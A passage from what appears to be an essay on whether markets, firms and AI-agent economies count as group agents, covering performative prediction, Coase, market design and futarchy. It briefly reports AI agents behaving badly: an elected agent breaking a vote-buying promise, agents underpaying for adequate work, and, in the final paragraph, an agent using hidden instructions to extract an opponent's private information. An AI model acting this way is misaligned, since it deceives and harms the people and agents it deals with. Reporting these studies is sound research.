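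Use of the model may also have helped to make it less accurate. In the 1980s, many large investors bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy based on the model that required them to sell more as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, and the futures contracts that portfolio insurers mainly used fell by 29%. On the model's assumptions, the probability of such a fall in the futures was about 10<sup>−160</sup>. A trader at one portfolio insurance firm warned that prices would "go to zero" if he made all the sales its strategy required. Since the crash, options on the same asset have had persistently different implied volatilities, a pattern traders call a skew.

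Critics dispute how much of this the formula caused, and MacKenzie accepts that nobody can be certain. The exchange opened at almost the same time as the formula was published, and competition between professional traders could have lowered prices without it. It is also hard to know how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

Other critics point to older markets. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, describe London investors who were already pricing options systematically in the late nineteenth century. Chambers, in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency before Black, Scholes and Merton*, finds that, by the formula's standard, commodity options between the world wars were no more mispriced than modern ones. Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, argue that traders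 rely on rules of thumb they adjust as they go. *On Performativity* (2017) concludes that the model never became self-fulfilling, and treats the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, found a skew in nineteenth-century prices too. This makes it less likely that the 1987 crash created the skew, but it doesn't explain why the skew was largely absent for a while before the crash. A good explanation would be that traders were following Black's instructions. Mixon also found that the general level of option prices is now much closer to what models predict than it was in the nineteenth century.

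MacKenzie does not claim that a formula can make itself true just because people believe it. If Black and Scholes had mistakenly doubled every price, buyers would have paid $20 for an option they could copy for $10, and they would have lost money until they gave up the formula.

The philosopher Uskali Maki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects to the word "performativity". J. L. Austin used "performative" for remarks such as "I apologise", which perform an action when somebody makes them. A formula that influences prices only causes them to change. MacKenzie and Bamford agree that they are describing causes. This weakens any argument from performativity to market agency. A company that says "We apologise" has apologised, and only an agent can do that. The option formula affected prices only because people like Gladstein saw a way to make money from it.

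### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of forecasts that influence what they predict. Let Risk(*f*, *g*) be the average error of forecast *f* when people have heard and acted on forecast *g*. Then:

- *f* is performatively stable if Risk(*f*, *f*) ≤ Risk(*f′*, *f*) for every alternative *f′*.
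- *f* is performatively optimal if Risk(*f*, *f*) ≤ Risk(*f′*, *f′*) for every alternative *f′*.

A stable forecast is the most accurate one for the situation it helped create. An optimal forecast has the smallest error of all possible forecasts when each is compared with the situation it would help create.

Merton's bank provides an example. Suppose an agency publishes the probability that a small bank will fail this year. If it published 0%, 10% of small banks would fail anyway. Each extra percentage point in the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise the failure rate by 0.8 points. The failure rate after a forecast *g* is therefore *q*(*g*) = 0.1 + 0.8*g*. If we count a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, and measure error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, then:

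Risk(*f*, *g*) = (*f* − *q*(*g*))² + *q*(*g*)(1 − *q*(*g*))

The first term is zero when the forecast equals the failure rate. The second is the error that remains because nobody knows which banks will fail.

Suppose the agency forecasts that 20% of the banks will fail, and 26% do. It publishes 26% the next year, and 30.8% fail. If it keeps updating this way, its forecast approaches 50%. The forecast is stable at that point because half the banks fail, as predicted, and the agency has no reason to change it.

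| Forecast | Banks that fail | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% (stable) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The stable forecast has the largest error of any forecast, because it makes each bank's fate as hard to predict as a coin toss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example in which methods for finding stable points lead to the worst possible forecast.

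The 50% forecast is also perfectly calibrated, so an agency that issued it would have an excellent forecasting record despite having caused 40 extra failures for every 100 banks. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to find forecasts that shape events and are still computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and asks whether such forecasts are valuable.

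The agency can arrive at 50% without knowing that it has any influence. If it did know and wanted only to minimise its error, it could publish either 0% or 100%, since the two are equally good by that measure. It would prefer 0% only if it also cared whether the banks survive.

Updating does not always lead to a stable forecast. Suppose farmers plant more onions when the forecast price is high, so that the price of a tonne is $120 minus the forecast. A forecast of $40 leads to a price of $80. If the forecaster always predicts the latest price, her next forecast of $80 leads to a price of $40, and the two figures alternate forever. If she moves only halfway from her old forecast to the latest price, she goes from $40 to $60, and the price is also $60. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes similar methods that slow down retraining to prevent large jumps.

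### Who acts on the representation

Traders, forecasters and exchanges all have representations of the market. The fourth premise concerns whether the market has one that it uses to govern itself. When a company's accounts show that it is running out of cash, its directors can respond by cutting spending. A market would need something that played a similar role to those accounts.

| Where the representation is | Example | Who acts on it |
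|---|---|---|
| In the minds or software of traders | Gladstein's view that options cost too much | Each trader, for his own profit |
| On display in the market | A share index | Anyone who has a use for it |
| In a system that governs the market | An automatic trading halt | To be settled |

An index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies, shows people how a market is doing, but it also influences that market. When the committee that runs the index adds a company, funds that have promised to copy the index buy the company's shares. But it is the committee and the fund managers who make these decisions, for their own reasons.

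The Chicago Board Options Exchange's VIX index comes closer to a self-description, since it uses option prices to estimate how much the S&P 500 will fluctuate. Traders can also bet on the VIX through futures contracts and funds. Nothing determines how the market as a whole should respond when the index rises, and one fund may sell shares to reduce its risk while another buys them because they look cheap.

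Trading halts are a stronger candidate, because they don't depend on what any trader decides to do. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes, so a measurement of the market changes what happens in it.

In 1987 people had to make such decisions themselves. John Phelan, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, kept it open the day after the crash because the White House had asked him not to close it. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange was still waiting for $400 million that morning. MacKenzie describes how Leo Melamed, one of its leaders, phoned the exchange's bank and persuaded it to cover the gap three minutes before trading was due to open. Automatic halts replace some of these judgments with a rule, but the exchanges set that rule and regulators approved it.

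A defender of market agency could reply that it doesn't matter who made the rule. A homeowner sets the thermostat, but the thermostat controls the heating, and List allows that a thermostat might be a trivial agent. However, a thermostat keeps turning the heating on until the room is warm. A trading halt does nothing to bring prices back up, and when it ends, traders can carry on selling. It is more like the switch that turns off a kettle when the water boils. Counting a halt as self-representation would make the fourth premise false of markets with automatic halts, but it would also mean that a kettle with such a switch represents itself.

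A clearinghouse can use a more sophisticated model of the market. When traders buy and sell options on American exchanges, each has a contract with the Options Clearing Corporation, which requires deposits because it would have to pay if a trader could not. MacKenzie discovered around 2000 that it was using a family of models in which extreme price movements are much more common than Black and Scholes assumed. It had adopted them to make such movements less likely. The clearinghouse was therefore using a model of the market to govern the market. But it is a company with managers and a purpose of its own, so we can explain what it does without attributing the model to the market itself.

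### Language models that trade with one another

AI traders could speed up these loops, since they can form a view of the market and act on it within seconds. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes how the agents' trades affect prices, which then affect what the agents perceive and do next. When a strategy succeeds, others copy it, which may make it unprofitable.

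Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, tested whether models forecast better when given information about such loops. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted whether prices would rise or fall during the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. Park anonymised the data so that the models could not simply recall what had happened. Park then gave them progressively more information about Soros's theory of reflexivity, and the effect on accuracy varied with the model and with how much past data it was given. The prices were historical, so the forecasts could not influence them, and the experiment does not test what happens when many forecasters use the theory at once.

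*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closer to a real loop. Each of its simulated markets had a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and traders that all ran on the same language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the asset's underlying value more closely. With no random traders left, the price still followed the value more closely with some models than with others, depending on how much each model traded in response to a given gap between the two.

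Strong responses can also overshoot when many traders notice the same gap. Suppose a share is $1 too cheap, and each trader who notices buys enough to raise its price by 10 cents. Ten traders would close the gap, but if thirty place their orders at the same moment, the price ends up $2 too high. Each trader could allow for the others by buying less, but would have to guess how many there are and whether they are holding back too. If all thirty worked for one firm, a manager could tell each one how much to buy.

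## The line between firms and markets in economies of AI agents

A manager can tell thirty traders how much to buy, which nobody in a market can do. But a firm, like a market, consists largely of people who have made contracts with one another. A shop buys an assistant's time much as it buys a farmer's apples. List and Pettit still count companies as group agents and markets as aggregates, so something other than contracts must separate the two, and economists have argued since the 1930s about what it is.

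### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. In economic theory, workers move to wherever their labour earns most, but a factory worker changes departments because somebody orders him to.

Coase answered that using prices has costs. A buyer has to find out what the prices are and then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A restaurant that hired its cook by the dish would have to negotiate repeatedly throughout the evening, whereas it can negotiate an employment contract once. In return for a wage, the cook agrees to follow the owner's directions within certain limits. The contract leaves the details open because neither of them can predict what the kitchen will need months later. Coase found the same feature in employment law, which lets an employer tell an employee what to do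 and how to do it, while an independent contractor promises only a result.

Giving orders saves a lot of haggling, but Coase argued that one enormous firm doesn't run everything because management gets harder as a firm grows, and managers put more people and machines to the wrong use. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm.

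In *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson set out a theory of which transactions end up inside firms. Because people can't foresee everything, all complex contracts have gaps. The gaps matter little when both sides can easily go elsewhere, as when a carmaker buys ordinary bolts. But suppose a supplier has built a press that can stamp doors for only one model of car. If the carmaker redesigns the door, the contract may not cover the cost of altering the press, and neither company can easily replace the other. They may argue for months over a matter that a manager could settle in an afternoon if the carmaker owned the press. In Williamson's theory, a manager's authority becomes more valuable as the two sides depend more on each other and as unforeseen changes get bigger.

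The line between firms and markets is not sharp. Coase conceded that a relationship can involve more or less direction, and in *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991) Williamson described hybrid forms between market and hierarchy. The owner of a fast-food franchise, for example, keeps the profits of her restaurant but must use the chain's recipes.

### The firm as a kind of market

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus" for contracts among workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. They argued that it makes little sense to ask which of these people are inside the firm and which are outside. They also thought that a firm behaves like a market, because its behaviour is the equilibrium reached by many people with conflicting aims. People often mistake organisations for persons with intentions, they remarked, but seldom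 make this mistake about the wheat market.

In *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, Gindis reads the definition as a response to American society and politics in the early and mid-1970s, and describes how Jensen and Meckling later used it in a public debate about corporate responsibility. This history doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

Jensen and Meckling's analysis of managers gives it some support. If a manager owns the whole firm, a $1,000 desk for his office costs him $1,000. If he has sold 90% of the shares, the desk costs him only $100, so he will probably spend more on such things, and the firm will be worth less than it would be with a single owner. Someone who assumed that the firm simply maximises profit would not predict this. That is a problem for List, whose case for group agents relies on how well economists can explain firms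 by treating each one as a single profit-maximiser.

However, the other shareholders can discourage purchases like the desks by limiting the manager's budget, tying his pay to profits or paying auditors to watch him. These measures work imperfectly, but they bring the firm's conduct closer to a goal, and nobody has the job of doing this for the wheat market.

Jensen and Meckling may be right about how firms reach decisions, but an equilibrium among people with conflicting aims can also produce a decision that a whole group then acts on. When a company's directors vote narrowly to open a bakery in Leeds, its recruiters, buyers and drivers all carry out the plan, including those who think it is a mistake. A market has no such decisions for its members to carry out, so when the price of wheat rises, each farmer decides for himself what to do about it.

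### Four criteria for a firm

The disagreement suggests four criteria for telling a firm from a market:

1. **Authority to direct.** Somebody can decide what a member does next without negotiating a new contract.
2. **A common account.** The profits and losses from everyone's work end up in one set of books.
3. **A shared objective.** Members work towards an aim of the group, whatever their own aims are.
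4. **A procedure for disputes.** The group can settle conflicts between its members without outside help.

Coase treated authority as the essential feature of a firm, but authority alone does not make a group an agent. A traffic officer, for example, directs drivers who are all going to different places. A platform that sets a market's rules also has some authority, though it usually governs how people trade, not what they make or buy.

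A shared account gives somebody a reason to accept a loss in one place for a larger gain in another. The cod crews fish too much because each boat keeps its own catch. A company that owned every boat would profit from holding some back. Jensen and Meckling also refer to such an account when they define a corporation partly by shareholders' claims on what is left after everyone else has been paid.

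People can work toward a firm's shared objective without caring about it. An airline's cleaner may not care whether the airline makes money, but she cleans the planes that its timetable requires. When two departments want the same lorry, a manager decides. Courts rarely hear such disputes, although they often hear disputes between companies. Having a manager decide lets the firm act on one view, as rules for conflicting majorities do for a court.

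A group that meets all four criteria has a goal and the means to pursue it, but it may not be a group agent. If a baker makes every decision in her shop, the shop's aims are hers, and the shop is not a separate agent. Competition law has its own way of deciding when several companies count as one, so the criteria are not a legal test.

### Which way AI moves the boundary

Coase's theory implies that a change in the cost of using markets will change what firms do for themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could cut this cost dramatically. An AI agent might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them, all at very little cost. It could also hold many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by asking in January 2026 about a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. If nothing else changed, firms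 would buy more from outsiders and shrink.

AI can also make markets harder to use. When it makes applying for a job almost effortless, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to choose between them. Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to find new ways to hide their true prices from AI shoppers.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the cost of running a firm may also fall. Human weaknesses usually limit a firm's size, because people communicate slowly and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, designers may be able to train them not to shirk, and a firm can copy what one agent learns to all the others. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which lower coordination costs can suddenly replace many specialised firms with a few large ones that operate across many industries.

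Whether AI shifts work from firms to markets depends on which falls further, the cost of contracting or the cost of supervision, as Coase noted in 1937 about the telephone. Suppose a furniture maker needs product photographs. Hiring an outside agency adds $30 per photograph for searching, negotiating and checking, while doing the work in-house adds $20 for supervision, so the firm takes its own photographs. If AI reduces these costs to $5 and $10, the firm will hire the agency. If AI reduces them to $5 and $2, contracting will cost a sixth of what it did, but the firm will still take its own photographs.

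An end to shirking would not clearly favour large firms, because a contractor's AI agents would work hard too, but in the contractor's interest. In the dispute over the door press, two tireless and perfectly loyal agents might exploit every gap in the contract for their respective companies. Easier negotiation would not give either company another press or another customer. I therefore expect AI to move routine purchases towards markets more than it moves work in which the two sides depend heavily on each other.

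Authority will have drawbacks as well. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify in advance everything they want it to do or avoid. An agent told to make $1 million might do so in ways its owner would never have approved. These arguments are mostly theoretical, and there is still little evidence about what size firms run by AI agents would reach.

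### Automated corporations

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how AI systems about as capable as humans might combine into something more capable than a large human organisation. They suggest that such systems could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, which might have representations and motivations distinct from those of their members. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. They also suggest that auctions and prices could coordinate vast numbers of AI agents in an economy.

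If human companies can be group agents, List's definition allows automated ones to be too. But a population's abilities are a poor guide to whether it is an agent. An economy of AI agents might solve problems that none of its members understands and still be an aggregate, like the thousands of people who save tin in Hayek's example. Fast communication might make a corporation less likely to have attitudes of its own, because a chief executive who can supervise everything may decide everything, as in the baker's shop.

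### Exchange and elections among AI agents

*From AGI to ASI* describes possibilities, but Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran an experiment to see what AI agents do when nobody gives them an economic strategy. They created 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents that ran on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus a small amount for each call to its model, and dropped out if its energy reached zero. An agent could earn 14, 22 or 34 units for solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but only three puzzles were available each day. The agents could also send messages, give each other energy and hold elections.

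In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers of energy, including 18 loans. Thirty-two rescued an agent that could not otherwise have covered its next daily charge. Nobody had told the agents to lend or to help one another. In a separate world without puzzles to solve, the agents talked a good deal but transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang conclude that communication and a way to make transfers were not enough without productive work. However, this was only one world, and its agents dropped out because they had used up their permitted model calls while they still had energy, so a gift of energy would not have saved any of them.

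Zhang and Shang also tested the effect of authority by letting the winner of each election assign the puzzles in half of the main worlds. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the system assigned the puzzles at random. With real authority, puzzles went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days on average, and the longest time any agent went without work fell by 1.5 days. But the winners also gave themselves more of the puzzles, and inequality in work and energy rose by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, an agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won, gave all three puzzles to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

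In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in matching worlds where running out did have consequences. The agents still competed to control the puzzles, promised access to them 36 times, and traded votes for access five times.

The experiment shows that AI agents can develop loans and political bargains without being told to. But the researchers supplied the elections and a way to make transfers, and language models learn about loans and campaign promises from human writing.

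None of these worlds contained a firm. An elected agent with real authority could direct work, and the others could vote it out, but each agent had its own energy and tried to keep itself going. What individual agents did for themselves and one another can explain the rescues, the broken promise and the winners' favouritism. Authority made the work more regular without giving the six agents a common goal.

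### Ten agents, one job

To see what difference the criteria make, suppose a customer will pay $1,000 to have a ten-chapter repair manual translated, and ten AI agents are available to do it.

In the first arrangement, a program called an orchestrator assigns each agent a chapter and pays for all the computing from one budget. In the second, a different program offers each chapter to the lowest bidder. Each agent works for a different principal, pays for computing from its own budget, and keeps its earnings for that principal.

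| Criterion | Orchestrator with one budget | Bidding with separate budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to direct | The orchestrator can give any agent a new task at any time | An agent does only the tasks it has won |
| Common account | One account receives the $1,000 and bears all the costs | Ten accounts gain or lose separately |
| Shared objective | A good translation at low cost | Each agent wants to earn more for its own principal |
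| Procedure for disputes | The orchestrator decides | The parties rely on their contracts or an outside arbitrator |

Both arrangements might produce the same translation, but they differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent that translated the first chapter chose a confusing word for "clutch". Correcting the chapter would cost $20 in computing but save each of the other nine agents $5, or $45 in total. The orchestrator orders the correction, and the project is $25 better off.

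Under the bidding arrangement, the first agent has already delivered its chapter and has no reason to spend another $20 on the correction. The other nine could pay it $3 each, which would give it a $7 profit and leave each of them $2 better off. Ten human translators might not bother to negotiate over such small sums, but AI agents could do it in seconds. Each of the nine would still prefer the other eight to pay, since their $24 would cover the correction.

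If the agents agree, the chapter gets corrected just as it would under the orchestrator. But an observer can explain the agreement entirely by what each agent gains from it. The orchestrator's order brings no separate gain to the agent that carries it out, so an explanation of the order has to mention the aim of the whole project.

The first arrangement therefore contains an agent with a goal for the whole job, but the arrangement as a whole may not be a group agent. If the orchestrator makes all the decisions and the ten translators only carry them out, the translators are like the baker's assistants. The arrangement would more plausibly be a group agent if the translators checked one another's work and a fixed procedure combined their judgments into views that no single agent held, as in a court.

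The second arrangement is a small market only because the budgets are really separate. For now, an AI agent's money normally belongs to a principal, who bears the losses. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways for the law to deal with AI agents that make contracts. It could require a person or company to be legally accountable for each agent, or it could give agents legal personality and assets that a court could seize. With legal personality, each of the ten translators could have an account in its own name. If a person or company had to be accountable for each translator instead, all ten budgets might belong to one company.

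### A firm with an internal auction

Suppose one company owns all ten translators, gives each of them 100 credits and lets them bid for chapters. Each agent tries to finish with as many credits as possible. Coase described a similar case, in which a department store may assign floor space to its departments by order or let them bid for it.

The bidding looks the same as before, but the company keeps the $1,000, and a manager can cancel an auction or settle a dispute over it. The company uses the agents' rival objectives to get the manual translated cheaply. If no agent will correct the first chapter, the manager can order one to do it or offer credits for the work. The company that runs the auction can be an agent even though the bidders on their own are an aggregate.

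This depends on what the manager can do. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, an elected agent's title mattered much less than its power to assign the puzzles. If the translators could exchange their credits for money that went to ten different principals, and an outside arbitrator settled their disputes, the company would be running a market even if it called the arrangement something else.

According to the blog Organizations and Markets, transaction cost economists ask why a hierarchy cannot copy mechanisms that work well in a market. One reason is that managers struggle to promise not to interfere. If they confiscate credits from whoever earns the most, human staff will soon stop trying to earn them. This may be less of a problem for a firm whose AI agents work hard regardless of what happens to their credits. Such a firm could hold daily auctions while keeping the power to overrule them. Its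 bids and prices might look just like a market's until a manager stepped in.

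## Designed markets and whose goals they serve

A manager who overrules an internal auction imposes the company's goal directly. Economists who design markets try to make this unnecessary. They state an objective, then choose rules under which traders who care only about their own gains will achieve it. A market with such rules, called a designed market, seems to have a goal that somebody can write down, which the ten people haggling over bicycles lacked.

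### Rules that make honesty pay

Suppose a charity has one bicycle and wants it to go to whoever values it most. It can't ask people how much they value it, because they would exaggerate. If the highest bidder had to pay her own bid, buyers would bid less than the bicycle is worth to them, and the one who values it most might bid too low and lose. In a second-price auction, each buyer submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

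Three buyers value the bicycle at $100, $80 and $65, and bid those amounts. The $100 buyer wins, pays $80 and gains $20. She would still have paid $80 if she had bid $90 or $500, but she would have lost the bicycle if she had bid $75. The $80 buyer could win only by bidding more than $100, and he would then pay $100 for something worth $80 to him. A buyer's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can't do better than bidding her true value. The charity achieves its aim even though no bidder shares it.

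Many designed markets don't use prices to decide who gets what. In *The Theory and Practice of Market Design*, Roth (2012) describes how Boston assigned children to schools. The city tried to give as many families as possible their first choice. A child who missed out on her first choice could find her second choice full of children who had listed it first, even if she had higher priority there. Parents therefore had reason to misstate their preferences. Under an alternative called deferred acceptance, schools hold applications provisionally and can drop a child if one with higher priority applies later. A family then loses nothing by listing its favourite school first, however popular it is.

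### Kidneys and advertisements

Designers can apply similar methods to very different ends. Kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If a husband can't donate to his wife but matches a stranger who needs a kidney, and the stranger's sister matches the wife, the two donors can swap. Nobody pays for a kidney, and buying one is illegal almost everywhere. The main goal is more transplants. Roth co-founded such a programme in New England, according to socialscience.international's *Alvin Roth*.

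A search engine that auctions advertising space usually wants revenue. Suppose two advertisers compete for one space, and each is equally likely to value it at any amount between nothing and $1. In a plain second-price auction, the space always goes to the advertiser who values it more, and the platform earns 33 cents on average. If the platform refuses to sell for less than 50 cents, its average revenue rises to about 42 cents, but the space stays empty a quarter of the time. The average total gain to the advertisers and the platform falls from 67 cents to 58. Bidding their true value is the advertisers' best strategy under both rules, so they bid the same way even though the two auctions serve different goals.

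### A market that stores its own forecast

A designer may also want information. A ferry company could open a prediction market on whether Saturday's ferry will leave late, but perhaps nobody would trade in it. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a program that people can trade with at any time, with a sponsor who covers its losses.

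The program keeps count of the contracts it has sold, *y* on a late departure and *n* on a punctual one, and calculates a cost function:

C = *b* ln(e<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>)

A trader pays the amount her purchase adds to C. The price of one more contract on a late departure is e<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> / (e<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>), which starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy late-departure contracts. The sponsor chooses *b*, and the larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price.

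Suppose *b* is $100. Dana, who thinks a late departure is 70% likely, buys about 85 contracts for $51.08, which brings the price to 70 cents. She stops there because another contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth. Eli, who thinks a late departure is 90% likely, then buys until the price is 90 cents.

| | Profit if the ferry is late | Profit if it is on time |
|---|---|---|
| Dana (50 to 70 cents) | $33.65 | −$51.08 |
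| Eli (70 to 90 cents) | $25.13 | −$109.86 |
| Ferry company | −$58.78 | $160.94 |

The company's loss depends only on the first and last prices, so a hundred traders who moved the price from 50 to 90 cents would cost it no more than these two. It can lose at most *b* ln 2, or $69.31. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan prove in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* that any market meeting a few intuitive conditions must set its prices with a convex cost function, such as Hanson's.

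The program calculates its forecast from the count of contracts, which is a state built into the market. This count is closer to the robot's record of where the cubes are than anything in an ordinary market is. But the program only quotes the forecast, which the company wants and pays for.

### Letting prices choose

A decision market uses prices to choose an action. Suppose the ferry company has to lease one of two boats for Saturday. Traders can buy a contract on each boat that pays $1 if the boat leaves on time and refunds their money if the company leases the other one. The company commits to leasing the boat whose contract has the higher price.

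Hanson has proposed governing whole countries this way, under a system he calls futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law if market prices implied that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

A decision market combines the parts of agency that ordinary markets keep separate. Its contracts specify a goal, its prices estimate how well each action would achieve that goal, and a decision rule selects an action based on those estimates. The rule may lead to a bad choice, however, because the price conditional on an action doesn't necessarily measure the action's effect.

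Suppose the company asks traders how punctual its ferry will be with and without another mechanic, but leaves the decision to managers who can inspect the engine. A ferry with a sound engine is on time 90% of the time either way. With a worn engine, it is on time 50% of the time without the mechanic and 70% with her. If the managers hire her only when the engine is worn, traders will expect 70% punctuality if she is hired and 90% if not, so hiring her appears to make the ferry less punctual even though it never does.

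Supporters of futarchy can reply that the decision should depend on prices alone, so that traders don't have to guess what managers know. But traders would still have to consider what other traders may find out. Suppose boat A has a 60% chance of leaving on time, and boat B has a new engine that is equally likely to work perfectly or not at all. The market is open on Monday and Tuesday, and the company leases the boat with the higher average price. There is an 80% chance that somebody will test the engine overnight and trade on the result.

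In ten typical cases, the test succeeds in four, fails in four and doesn't happen in two. If it fails, the price of B collapses, the company leases A, and anyone who bought B on Monday gets a refund. In the other six cases the contract stands, paying out in five of them. Risk-neutral traders therefore pay 83 cents for B on Monday. If nobody tests the engine, B falls to 50 cents on Tuesday, but its average is still about 67 cents against 60 for A, so the company leases B even though every trader now knows A is the better choice.

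Using only the closing price would fix this example, but would make it easier for someone to change the decision with a large last-minute order. The company could also choose the boat by lot one time in twenty, and refund the contracts the rest of the time. The choice of boat would then reveal nothing about its quality whenever the contracts stood, so the prices would measure how each boat would perform. But the company would sometimes lease the worse boat by lot, and traders who expect a refund 95% of the time have less reason to do research.

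MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used a form of futarchy since 2023. Each proposal opens two markets in MetaDAO's own token. Trades in the first count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails. Broadly, the proposal passes if the token's average price over several days is sufficiently higher in the first market. Traders have used these markets to decide on spending and founders' pay, and other crypto projects have adopted the method. Averaging protects against last-minute orders but still allows the kind of mistake the ferry company made. MetaDAO's decisions are also hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what the token would have been worth under the opposite decision.

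### Who owns the objective

Pettit holds that a system is not an agent if somebody rigs its responses from outside, as a puppeteer does with a marionette. This suggests that the goal of a designed market belongs to the designer.

The comparison is not exact, because a puppeteer chooses every movement, while a designer chooses rules and may not know who will trade with whom. Having a designer does not rule out agency, since somebody built Pettit's robot and gave it the goal of filling the bin. Agency depends on who responds when the goal is not being met. The robot itself reaches for a cube that has moved. If Boston's families start hiding their preferences, the assignment system runs unchanged until officials replace it. If advertisers pay too little, the platform raises its minimum price. In the last two cases, the designer makes the corrections that require having the goal.

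Traders can also design the market they use. By 1940, American hospitals were hiring medical students two years before graduation to get ahead of one another. Roth reports that editorials in medical journals called for a halt, but neither hospitals nor students could stop themselves. In the early 1950s, after other remedies had failed, they together created a central clearinghouse. If such participants keep a committee that can revise the rules, they may well form a group agent, but that agent runs the market rather than being the market itself, like a company that auctions work to its own staff.

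Code that nobody can change is a harder test because no designer remains to adjust it. Suppose the charity's second-price auction runs forever on a blockchain after the charity has closed. If the $80 buyer accepts $5 to stay out, the $100 buyer gets the bicycle for $65. If the $65 buyer later bribes both of them to stay away, the bicycle goes to the person who values it least. The code records only bids, so it can't detect or correct the failure. Similarly, the chute that fills the bin keeps its useful slope after its builder has died but does nothing about a cube that falls off.

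An unchangeable futarchy, by contrast, has a reasonable claim to be a simple agent by List's definition. Suppose the ferry company's decision market runs on code that controls the company's money, leases boats and receives reliable reports of departure times. If boat A breaks down, its price falls and the code leases B. If both become unreliable and somebody proposes a third boat, the code leases that one once traders expect it to do better. No person directs these choices, and an observer could predict much of what the system does by assuming that it wants punctual ferries, even if none of its traders care about punctuality.

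This claim is about the market together with the code that acts on its prices. Without the code, the contracts would still have prices, but those prices would not lead to any leases. The system also depends on people to propose actions and report results. A boat owner who stands to earn $10,000 from a lease might accept a $2,000 loss to push up the price of his boat's contract, and the system would then serve his goal unless other traders saw a profit in betting against him.

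### Rules for AI traders

Markets for AI agents are young enough that people can still choose many of their rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify such economies by whether they arise by design or spontaneously, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. They think we are heading towards a vast, spontaneous agent economy whose crises could easily spread to the human one.

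Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. Their aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that no user should prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They concede that a more capable agent may get more out of the same budget. They also suggest "mission economies", in which payments direct agents towards a public goal such as dealing with climate change. The agents would not need to care about the climate, and some might find ways to collect the payments without helping. The goal would belong to whoever set the mission, and Tomašev and colleagues think missions should be decided democratically.

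A designer's intentions are a poor guide to what a rule will do. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 AI agents running on five models traded jobs such as coding and data analysis. The agent that posted a job chose among sealed bids, inspected the finished work and decided whether to pay the full price or as little as half. Each completed job produced 1.58 times as much value, net of computing costs, as when agents did their own jobs. But buyers underpaid for 14% of adequate work.

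Liu and colleagues then changed the rules. When they showed agents which model their trading partners ran on, a change that might be expected to improve accountability, agents traded much more with others on the same model, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. When they removed the poorest agents six times as fast, quality and wealth both fell sharply. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce disputes over payment. The designers had not aimed for the orderly split between models, and the agents' individual choices of partner are enough to explain it.

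Developers can also build rules into the trading agents themselves. Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while still respecting a fair outcome, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The company is working on norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. It has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Suspicion is sometimes justified. In one of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, an agent used hidden instructions to try to make its opponent reveal private information.

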